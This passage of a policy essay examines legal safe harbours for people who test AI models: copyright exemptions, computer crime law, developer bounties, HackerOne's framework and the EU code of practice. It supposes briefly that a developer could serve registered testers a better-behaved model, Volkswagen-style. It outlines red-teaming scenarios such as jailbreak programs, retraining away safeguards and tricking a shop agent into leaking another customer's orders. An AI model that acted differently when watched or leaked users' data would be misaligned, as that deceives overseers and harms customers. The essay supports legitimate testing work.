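*Frontier AI Auditing* would bring back something close to the old rule by making protection conditional on avoiding "conduct that would independently violate applicable laws". Few people want to protect lawbreakers, but testers need a safe harbour partly because they cannot be sure what the CFAA forbids. If a mistake about one law removed their protection under every other, they would lose the safe harbour when they most needed it.

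The 2021 version is therefore the better model, though it also needs a change. It names the CFAA among the laws that still apply, and AI testers worry about that act and about contracts more than they worry about section 1201. The rule should list the claims that it blocks:

> The developer may not use its terms of service, section 1201 or laws on unauthorised computer access to sue or penalise the tester for protected testing. This rule is not a defence to other claims or to criminal charges. A tester who breaks another law does not lose the protection for that reason alone.

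Latvia's draft law offers some precedent for overriding contracts. According to its explanatory note, organisations cannot use restrictive terms to narrow the rights in the law.

A rule should also be explicit about criminal charges. In August 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum allowing approved companies to carry out cyber operations against foreign criminal groups. *Policy Pulse* reported that the law firm Crowell & Moring had concluded that the memorandum purported to give immunity from federal prosecution but apparently no protection from civil suits. The draft wording for AI testers, by contrast, stops the developer from suing but leaves prosecutors free to act. Only a change in criminal law or prosecution policy could fill that gap.

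A tester might run five hundred prompts on an image generator to look for racial stereotypes, then try to make it produce sexual images of children. If the generator produces them, the tester may have committed a serious crime, and this rule gives no defence to it. The developer still could not sue over the first five hundred prompts, but it could close the account because of the last prompt.

### Delayed effect

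The 2015 exemption's twelve-month delay would not work for AI testing. Cars stay on the road for many years, so researchers who waited until October 2016 could still study the car models that had worried them. AI models change much faster, and a tester who had to wait a year would often be studying a model that most people no longer used. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model for offensive security work, on 10 August 2026. By 3 September, OpenAI had rated its forthcoming GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, a level that no earlier model had reached on the company's own scale.

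A delay also restrains only honest testers. Even in 2015, the Librarian of Congress considered some research too urgent to postpone and let work on voting machines begin at once.

Regulators and developers may still need time to deal with a particular danger. Anthropic's pause is a more suitable precedent than the vehicle delay, because it lasted weeks and covered one kind of testing on unreleased models. Any similar pause in a safe harbour should apply to a named danger and have an end date. The developer should not be able to renew the pause alone, because the developer could then suspend outside testing whenever the results became embarrassing.

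### Supplying tools

The ban on supplying tools should not carry over to AI testing either. It comes from the anti-trafficking provisions, not the exemptions. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy reports the Copyright Office's view that jailbreak prompts alone do not violate section 1201. If that is right, sharing a list of such prompts probably doesn't count as supplying a circumvention tool. A safe harbour that copied the ban would take away a freedom that testers already appear to have.

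AI testers also need to share their methods more than mechanics do. A mechanic can confirm a repair by starting the tractor, but a claim that one model is more biased than another means little unless other people can put the same questions to both models and score the answers the same way. Sharing also helps developers, who need the questions to reproduce a failure.

The case for limiting how testers share their methods is that programs that generate jailbreaks automatically would save a malicious user a great deal of work. The exemption for analysing books and films offers a model here too. It allows a university to let researchers from other nonprofit universities use its collection if they connect securely and prove who they are. AI testers could share dangerous methods in much the same way, but limiting access to nonprofit universities would exclude journalists and independent testers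 for no good reason.

The tester may share questions, scoring methods and software. During the waiting period for a dangerous method, the tester may share it only with the developer and with people who need it for testing and agree to keep it secure.

Suppose a researcher writes a program that defeats the safeguards of several companies' models. The researcher could immediately publish the results and the harmless test questions, and send the program to those companies and to other laboratories that want to check it. It would still be difficult to decide who counts as a genuine tester. The researcher should make reasonable checks but should not be liable if a recipient lies convincingly.

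### Three cases

The table applies the revised conditions to three imagined projects. The university group has downloaded an open-weight model. The journalist pays for an ordinary chatbot account. The third researcher is testing a shop's customer service agent, which runs on the shop's servers and can look up orders.

| Condition | Verdict | University group | Journalist | Agent researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
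| Lawful possession | Carries over if changed to lawful access | Met by the downloaded copy | Met by the paid account | Met for the researcher's own customer accounts |
| Help from others | Carries over | Students and colleagues may help | A data analyst may help | Helpers must follow the same limits |
| Stated purpose | Carries over if changed | Met | Met, although the newspaper profits | Met |
| Safe environment | Carries over if changed | An offline machine is enough | No real child receives the advice | Needs planted data and a block on real actions |
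| Use of results | Carries over if changed | Bias results at once, dangerous methods later | May publish at once without harmful details | Must report and withhold a working attack |
| Excluded subsystems | Carries over if changed | No other customers are involved | Not affected | Real customers' records are off limits |
| Other laws | Carries over if changed | Other legal claims remain | Defamation law still applies | Privacy and computer crime laws are a real risk |
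| Delayed effect | Fails | May start at once | May start at once | May start at once, except during a specific pause |
| No supply of tools | Fails | May share questions, but not a dangerous altered model | May publish the questions | May share the attack only with people who will secure it |

The university group wants to know whether the model favours men when it ranks job applicants, and whether a little extra training makes it give instructions for making explosives. The group can publish the hiring results at once. Publishing the retraining result is riskier because the developer cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded, but waiting ninety days would give companies that run the model time to add filters.

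The group should also not release its retrained model. The exemption for repairing games consoles requires repairers to restore any protection measures they disabled. The same principle would let the group remove safeguards for an experiment, as long as it does not release the altered model to the public. The group meets every condition easily but gains less from a safe harbour than the other two, since it has no account to lose. It would benefit mainly from a promise that the developer will not sue for breach of the model's licence.

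The journalist pretends to be a fourteen-year-old who wants to lose weight quickly, and holds several hundred conversations with the chatbot. The false age is part of the test, and the journalist has not used a real person's identity to get the account. The newspaper can describe dangerous dieting advice without printing all of it, and would normally ask the company for comment before publication. A general ninety-day wait would be much harder to justify, because children would keep using the chatbot while their parents did not know about the advice.

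This case depends on the developer's duty to keep the account open. Without that duty, the developer could end the investigation after the first worrying conversation. Advance registration would help the developer recognise the journalist, but it would also allow the developer to give registered testers a better-behaved model, much as Volkswagen's software detected official emissions tests and reduced emissions during them. Journalists should therefore be able to keep a dated plan privately and produce it only if the developer objects.

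The agent researcher wants to know whether a customer can trick the shop's agent into revealing someone else's orders. The researcher can begin safely by opening two customer accounts, placing an order with an invented name and address in one, and using the other to try to obtain that order. If the agent reveals it, the researcher has demonstrated the flaw without exposing a real customer.

If the agent instead reveals a stranger's order, the researcher should stop, report the leak and delete the copy. Trying more names to count the exposed records would fall outside the protection, even though the number would help the shop and its customers judge the danger. The shop can work out that number from its own records.

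The law is also less favourable here than in the other two cases. Other customers' orders are plausibly a part of the computer that is off limits to the researcher, in the sense the Supreme Court used in *Van Buren*. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning about Perplexity, a court could also treat the researcher as the person who accessed the records when the agent fetched them. That ruling concerned an agent working for its own user, so a court might treat the shop's agent differently, but a researcher would be unwise to rely on that.

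Permission is also more complicated. The shop may have rented the underlying model from an AI developer, and a promise from that developer would not bind the shop. The researcher needs protection from both companies, and neither can consent on behalf of the customers whose orders the agent can read.

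## Who could grant AI testers legal protection

The Librarian of Congress adopted the conditions for using the vehicle and security research exemptions through the triennial rulemaking. Other bodies can use the same conditions without going through that rulemaking, and some already do. The Justice Department took its definition of good-faith security research from the Register of Copyrights. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a guide for companies that invite outsiders to report flaws, repeats the department's version almost word for word.

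IBM (2025) uses nearly the same definition in its promise to outside researchers, but requires them to avoid harm to "individuals, the public, and IBM". Bad publicity could count as harm to IBM, so this wording might let the company object to an accurate report. Who issues a safe harbour can therefore affect its wording as well as its reach.

| Issuer | Whom it binds | Risks it can remove | How long it lasts | Who can withdraw it |
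|---|---|---|---|---|
| Librarian of Congress, by exemption | Copyright owners and prosecutors | Claims and charges for circumvention under section 1201 | Three years, renewable | The Librarian, by not renewing it; Congress; a court that finds it unlawful |
| Justice Department, by charging policy | Federal prosecutors | Most federal charges under the CFAA for security research | No fixed term | The department |
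| An AI developer, by promise | That developer | Its own lawsuits, and account closures if it promises not to make them | As long as the developer keeps it | The developer |
| European Commission, through its code of practice | Developers that sign | Lawsuits and lost access, for evaluators the developer has accepted | As long as the developer remains a signatory | The developer, by leaving |
| Congress, by statute | Developers, prosecutors and courts throughout the country | Any of the legal risks, and loss of access | No end date unless Congress sets one | Congress |
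| A state legislature, by statute | Developers that do business there, and state prosecutors | Contract claims, state computer crime charges and perhaps loss of access | No end date unless the state sets one | The state, or Congress by overriding it |

### The case for periodic rulemaking

Participants in the triennial rulemaking have to argue in public. When General Motors and the film studios opposed exemptions, they had to file reasons that the supporters could read and answer, and the Register had to explain which side she found more convincing. A party that loses can ask a court to set aside an arbitrary decision. An AI developer can rewrite its usage policy without giving any explanation.

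The Register of Copyrights gets advice from outside experts on the devices. The Food and Drug Administration warned about the danger of testing pacemakers that patients were using, and the Justice Department's computer crime lawyers supported wider research. An AI rule would need similar advice from specialists in biological weapons, privacy and discrimination, whom a copyright office does not employ.

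Regular revision has also improved the exemptions, removing the most troublesome 2015 restrictions by 2021. But Congress has left the permanent exemption for security testing largely unchanged since 1998.

### The burden on volunteers

These benefits depend on people who mostly work without pay. Weinberg, in *Unbalanced Interests*, counted 96 participants in the cycle that ended in 2024, who together filed more than 1,000 pages. Of the 78 who supported exemptions, 62 had no direct financial interest in the result, while 16 of the 18 opponents did. Weinberg has petitioned for exemptions himself and wants Congress to reform or repeal the ban, but his figures come from a public record, where readers can check them.

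Tushnet (2016), in *1201 roundtable, evidentiary and procedural issues in rulemaking process*, estimated that the Organization for Transformative Works, a nonprofit that represents fans who make new works from existing ones, spent 500 to 600 hours on its share of the work. The Copyright Office has since introduced streamlined renewal, which makes keeping an uncontested exemption much less work, but winning a new one can still take a lot of effort. Supporters and opponents of an exemption for film clips in documentaries and parodies fought over it in every cycle from 2010 to 2021, and Weinberg counts more than 1,200 pages of comments from over 70 participants.

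A petitioner who drops out will probably lose. In 2021 FloSports, a sports streaming company, asked for an exemption to record live broadcasts but did not take part in the comment rounds. The Free Software Foundation filed a supporting comment with 230 individual signatures, but the Copyright Office found the proposal too unclear and did not investigate further. The Office acknowledges that it can gather facts itself but leaves that to the participants. Jonathan Weiss's petition on AI bias could have ended the same way if the Hacking Policy Council and a group of academics had not taken it up.

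An exemption can also lapse because nobody is available to defend it. According to Weinberg, this appears to have happened in 2024 to one that let disabled players use alternative video game controllers. Nobody had argued that players no longer needed it. Weinberg suggests that Congress let the Office renew unopposed exemptions on its own initiative, which would have reduced the number of participants in 2024 from 96 to 63. He also suggests paying the groups that represent the public.

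Copyright owners seldom sue over circumvention alone, so an exemption might not remove enough risk for volunteers to accept the burden. Weinberg found 34 lawsuits that included a circumvention claim while the previous exemptions were in force, and judged that only 12 had much to do with the purpose of the ban. All 12 also alleged copyright infringement. The count understates the pressure on researchers because it leaves out threatening letters that ended a project before a lawsuit. Still, it supports Perlmutter's view that section 1201 was not the main obstacle for people testing hosted models.

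Weinberg also proposes that Congress apply the ban on circumvention only to people who also infringe copyright, which would help AI testers more than a new exemption. Perlmutter thought that the AI research she considered probably did not infringe, so those researchers would no longer need to petition for an exemption. They would still face the CFAA and the developers' terms, which are outside the Copyright Office's powers. The Librarian has acknowledged such limits before, and NTIA agreed after an earlier cycle that some problems with locked technology "may require a broader solution" than the rulemaking.

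### How the medical device exemption lost its easy renewal

Because exemptions expire, keeping one can take a lot of work even after supporters have won it, as the exemption for repairing medical devices shows. In the previous cycle, Philips, the Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance and the American Consumer Institute all opposed its renewal. According to TechNation, they mainly argued that the Food and Drug Administration did not regulate or monitor independent repairers. The Office considered this a matter for other regulators, and the Librarian renewed the exemption in 2024.

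The D.C. Circuit ruled against device makers on 1 September 2026, when the record contained no evidence of a separate market for repair software. By 28 September, the deadline for comments on renewal petitions, AdvaMed had supplied some evidence of one, and AdvaMed, Philips and a coalition of film, music and games associations had all opposed renewal.

According to Gayed, eight organisations and individuals had asked for renewal, including iFixit and the equipment servicing company Trimedx. The Office disregarded one of the petitions because it was only two short sentences long. Trimedx described a repair to a hospital's machine for which it could not get the software keys, so the hospital had to pay the manufacturer's inflated price or leave the machine out of use. The petitioners could therefore show that they still needed the exemption, but not that the old evidence about the software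 market was still reliable. On 28 October the Office sent the exemption to full review.

The device makers have not yet won anything permanent. According to DOTmed, the exemption runs until October 2027, and its supporters can answer the new evidence in up to twenty-five pages of comments. The Office also has a reasonable argument for what it did. If manufacturers have begun to sell repair software separately, the effect on the market may have changed, and a careful agency should look again.

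But opponents only had to raise a doubt to make supporters prove their whole case again. AI developers could exploit this imbalance more easily, because they change their models, safeguards and prices several times a year, while a hospital scanner may stay in use for a decade. A developer could almost always find a new fact to cast doubt on a three-year-old record. A rule for AI testing should still be reviewed regularly, but the protection could continue unless the reviewing body found a reason to end it. Congress would have to choose that arrangement, because every exemption expires under the current statute.

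### The dispute over the Copyright Office

The rulemaking also depends on who controls the Copyright Office, which the courts and Congress have not settled. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed the Librarian of Congress, Carla Hayden. Two days later, just after the Office published a report on whether training AI models on copyrighted works is fair use, he dismissed Perlmutter. She sued, and the D.C. Circuit let her stay in office while the case continued.

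The administration asked the Supreme Court to lift that order, and the Court refused on 30 June 2026, as reported in Roll Call's *Supreme Court says Library of Congress official can stay in job* (2026). The Court did not decide whether the dismissal was lawful. In the autumn the administration returned to the D.C. Circuit and argued that a Supreme Court decision temporarily protecting Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, did not entitle Perlmutter to the same protection, according to Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*. Her lawsuit was still undecided then.

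H.R. 6028, the House bill that would reorganise the Office, would remove the Librarian from the rulemaking, so the Register alone would grant exemptions (Congressional Record, *Legislative Branch Agencies Clarification Act*, 2026). The practical change is smaller than it sounds, because Weinberg found only one case in which a Librarian had overruled a Register's recommendation.

The method of appointment matters more. Under the bill, the President would appoint the Register to a ten-year term with the Senate's consent. Senior members of four congressional committees would first recommend three candidates, but the bill provides only that the President "may consider" them. Bloomberg Government's *House Passes Bill to Move Copyright Office to Executive Branch* (2026) describes the bill as a step towards letting the President appoint and dismiss the Register.

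The Register must currently consult the NTIA, report its views to the Librarian and comment on them. A less noticeable amendment in the bill would keep only the duty to consult. In 2024 the best case for AI testers was in the NTIA's letter, and Perlmutter had to explain why she disagreed. A future Register could leave such a letter unanswered, though a court might object if it contained an important point.

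The bill has support from both parties. Joe Morelle, the senior Democrat on the Committee on House Administration, backed it in a speech included in the committee Democrats' *House Passes Legislative Branch Improvements Legislation* (2026). Its supporters can argue that an official who makes rules for the whole country should answer to an elected President, and that a ten-year term would outlast any one presidency. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) has opposed having a Register appointed by the President for nearly a decade because it expects this would make the Office more political.

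Both arguments have some merit, but AI testers have particular reason to worry about political control. Large AI developers have far more influence in Washington than the researchers who test their products, and a Register who wanted to please the President would have to consider that influence. The House passed the bill by voice vote on 8 June 2026. LegiScan's *US HB6028* records that the Senate received it the next day, and the Senate had taken no further action by September. If the bill becomes law before October 2027, the next set of exemptions could be the first that a Register issues alone.

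### What AI developers offer

Developers can protect testers faster than any government can, because they only need to change their own terms. As of late 2026, however, they mostly offered invited testers rewards or access.

| Developer | What it offers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A public bounty for some safety flaws, private bounties for jailbreaks, and a network of vetted red-teamers | Safety testing that OpenAI has not asked for |
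| Anthropic | A policy for reporting security flaws, and bounties for jailbreaks | Jailbreaking without Anthropic's permission |
| Google | Rewards, since October 2025, for security flaws in its AI products | Jailbreaks and harmful answers, which users report as ordinary feedback |
| IBM | A promise to protect security research | Failures that are not security flaws |

None of these programmes protects an uninvited tester who jailbreaks a public chatbot. Bounties do pay people for work they might otherwise do for nothing, and invited testers may see a model before its release or without its usual filters, but the developer decides what gets tested. OpenAI selects the members of its red-teaming network by application and can choose which of them work on each project. Johnson reports that some members take part for as little as five to ten hours a year.

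Anthropic's policy on security flaws shows that terms written for security research may not suit other research. Johnson reports that researchers may do only what is "minimally required" to prove that a vulnerability exists. This limit makes sense for a flaw that lets a stranger read private files, since reading one file proves the flaw exists, but not for a study of racial bias, which may need thousands of prompts to show that a difference in the answers is not due to chance. The policy also requires researchers to notify Anthropic before they reveal a flaw to anyone else, although the company supports their right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing.

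### HackerOne's framework

HackerOne (2026) tried to fill the gap on 20 January with its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard statement that companies can adopt. The statement covers safety bypasses, unintended outputs and other model behaviour as well as security flaws. According to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*, a company that adopts it promises not to take legal action against researchers, to exempt them in part from restrictive terms of service, and to support them if someone else brings a claim over authorised research.

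HackerOne's guide addresses several weaknesses that Longpre and colleagues found in company policies in 2024. Under the guide, a company should try to agree with the researcher on whether the research was done in good faith, rather than decide alone, and should look to accepted practice if they can't agree. The company should not withdraw protection from research that has already qualified. It also should not make protection depend on whether the researcher accepted certain terms when reporting the flaw, since the research happened before the report.

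The framework still lets the company make the most important choices. HackerOne applies its older statement for security research by default, but a company must choose to adopt the AI statement. After that, only HackerOne's staff can switch it off, so a company cannot remove it in anger. Adopting the statement also does not change which systems a company has opened to testing, so a developer could presumably display the badge while leaving out its main chatbot.

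None of the three promises expressly bars a company from closing a researcher's account. A researcher could argue that a company that has waived its terms may not close an account for breaking them, but the company might reply that it can choose its customers for any reason. The promises also cover only systems that the company owns or controls, so a shop's promise would not bind the developer of a model the shop rents.

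Earlier experience gives some reason to expect companies to accept such terms. General Motors and John Deere opposed the security research exemption for vehicles in 2015, and HackerOne lists both among the organisations that offer a safe harbour for security research. They may have found outside reports useful, or decided that they had less to lose once the exemption was in place. HackerOne lists no adopters of the AI statement in the same guide. It sells testing services to the companies it wants to persuade, so it has a commercial reason to make the statement easy for them to accept.

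### The EU's code of practice

The European Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, contains the most detailed promise to outside evaluators so far. Independent experts wrote it to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models, which the act treats as posing "systemic risk".

Developers that sign the chapter agree to give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to these models after release. The evaluators should get the most capable version, the model's written reasoning where it exists, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers must publish their criteria for choosing evaluators and may not train models on the tests without permission.

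They also promise not to take "legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for testing or publishing. This covers both lawsuits and closed accounts, as the 2024 safe harbour proposal did. In return, the evaluators must meet five conditions:

- They do not deliberately disrupt the service without permission.
- They do not deliberately misuse confidential user data, and if they come across such data, they take only what they need, keep it private and delete it.
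- They do not deliberately use their access in ways that seriously endanger the public.
- They do not use their findings to threaten anyone.
- They follow the developer's published procedure for disclosing flaws.

The last condition could have let developers suppress unfavorable findings, but under the code they may not delay publication for more than thirty business days, about six weeks. A longer delay is allowed only if it is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase the danger. The 2024 proposal would usually have allowed ninety days.

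The code protects far fewer people than that proposal. It covers only evaluators whom the developer has accepted, and it does not define an adequate number of them. A developer need not give them access to a model if it can show that the model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one already assessed. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code but can still forbid uninvited red-teaming, because ordinary customers are not among the chosen evaluators. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral also signed, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

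Signing the code is voluntary, and a developer may comply with the AI Act in another way. A signatory's promise is still stronger than a company's own policy, because the Commission can take it into account when enforcing the act and has been able to fine developers of these models since August 2026. An evaluator who loses access can complain to the Commission's AI Office, but the code does not give evaluators a right to sue.

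### National laws for security researchers

Some European countries have gone further and changed their criminal law to protect security research. Belgium did so in 2023 and rewrote the rules in 2024. A researcher there may look for a vulnerability without the owner's permission if they intend no harm and do only what is needed to prove and report it. They must send a first report to the organisation and the national cybersecurity authority within 24 hours of discovering it, and a full report within 72 hours. They may not publish their findings without the authority's consent.

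Portugal followed in December 2025 with an amendment to its cybercrime law. Researchers' only aims must be to find vulnerabilities they did not create and to improve security by reporting them. They may accept their normal professional pay but no other financial gain. The law rules out phishing, password theft and attacks that overload a system. Researchers have ten days after the owner fixes the flaw to delete any data they obtained.

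Both laws protect people who test a server that belongs to someone else, which the American exemption for security research cannot do. Sam Curry's work on Kia's website would have had a reasonable chance of qualifying under Belgian law if he had reported it in time. However, both laws control publication more strictly than the American exemption, especially the Belgian one. The American exemption lets researchers publish without asking anyone, and a rule like Belgium's would face a serious First Amendment challenge in the United States.

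In December 2025 Britain's security minister, Dan Jarvis, said that the government was looking at a defence for researchers under the Computer Misuse Act 1990. The act makes unauthorised access a crime and has no defence for people who meant well. In November 2025 the government also proposed a measure specific to AI, which would let approved developers and child protection groups test whether image models can produce sexual images of children. Such testing would otherwise be a crime. The proposal addresses the one risk to AI testers that no company can waive, but only for approved bodies.

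The Belgian and Portuguese laws concern vulnerabilities in computer systems. They would probably cover someone who tricks an AI assistant into revealing a stranger's emails, but not someone who measures whether a model ranks women below men. They protect researchers from criminal charges but don't require a company to keep a researcher's account open. A country could start from these laws to protect AI testing, but it would have to extend them to other kinds of failure and address the developer's terms of service.

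### Bills in the United States

None of the prominent American AI laws and bills of 2025 protects outside testers. California's SB 53, signed that September, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and protects certain employees who report serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act also imposes safety duties on large developers but gives no safe harbour to people who test their models without permission. In Congress, the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover only employees and contractors. State legislators introduced more than a thousand AI bills that year, so a less prominent one may protect outside testers.

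These measures protect insiders because American law already has rules for employees who report dangers at banks and airlines, and Congress can copy them. It is harder to write a law protecting an outsider who broke the terms of service to find the same danger. Insiders also know things that outsiders cannot discover by sending prompts. But employees may not notice failures that mainly affect people unlike themselves, and outside testers can look for those failures.

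The Federation of American Scientists proposed adding a safe harbour for research on generative AI to the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill on social media research that Congress has not passed. The bill would require social media companies to share data with approved researchers and would protect some researchers who collect public data themselves. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy hoped that renewing the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields organisations from liability when they share information about threats, would give Congress a chance to protect AI testers. The center also reported in 2024 that the Justice Department was exploring protection for people who disclose AI flaws. HackerOne was still waiting for the department's guidance in January 2026.

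The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 is a useful precedent for dealing with contracts, the risk that researchers mention most. It voids any clause in a company's standard terms that forbids customers to post honest reviews. Congress could also void clauses that ban good-faith testing. The comparison is not exact, because a customer can post a review without using the company's service again, while testers need continued access to the chatbot. If a law only voided the clause, a developer could not sue testers for breaking it but could still suspend their accounts.

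States could act without waiting for Congress, because contract law is mostly state law. A state could refuse to enforce terms that forbid protected testing and could exempt testers from its own computer crime law. It could not change section 1201 or the CFAA, and developers would probably challenge any state law requiring them to keep serving testers, as carmakers have challenged Maine's repair law. A tester might also have agreed to terms that send disputes to another state's courts. Congress has the most power to protect testers, because a federal statute would avoid these problems and could cover every risk at once, but so far it has been one of the slowest bodies to act.

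### Protection from liability and a right of access

A safe harbour from liability protects the tester from legal action by the developer, the prosecutor or both. A right of access requires the developer to give the tester access to its system, much as the order against John Deere requires the company to supply tools.

The argument for protecting testers from liability first is that this protection can cover everyone and developers would give up little, since they seem to sue testers only rarely. No official has to decide in advance who is a real researcher, because the conditions apply to what people do. An artist such as Reid Southen would qualify on the same terms as a university. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model needs no other protection.

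However, protection from lawsuits does not stop a company from closing the account a tester uses to access a hosted model. Some failures also cannot be detected through an ordinary account. A tester may need to see the model's reasoning, use a version without filters, or get a promise that the model will not change during the experiment.

Someone must pay for the testers' computing and keep dangerous versions of the model secure, so a developer or regulator must limit how many testers get access and choose between applicants. That choice favours well-connected institutions. If the developer chooses, evaluators have reason to avoid offending it so that they are invited again.

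The argument for combining protected access with legal protection is that evaluators can be more honest if they can't lose access for publishing, and can use that access more fully if they don't fear a lawsuit. The EU's code combines the two for this reason, but it gives both to the same small group, so anyone the developer has not chosen gets neither.

A law could combine them without that drawback by setting different entry requirements for each. Anyone who tested an ordinary public service under the stated conditions would be protected from lawsuits and could keep their account. Only people who wanted more than an ordinary customer gets, such as a model without safeguards, would have to be vetted, preferably by someone other than the developer. If a duty to provide deeper access would keep the bill from passing, lawmakers might reasonably pass the protection from liability first, provided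 that they also stopped developers from closing accounts over protected tests.
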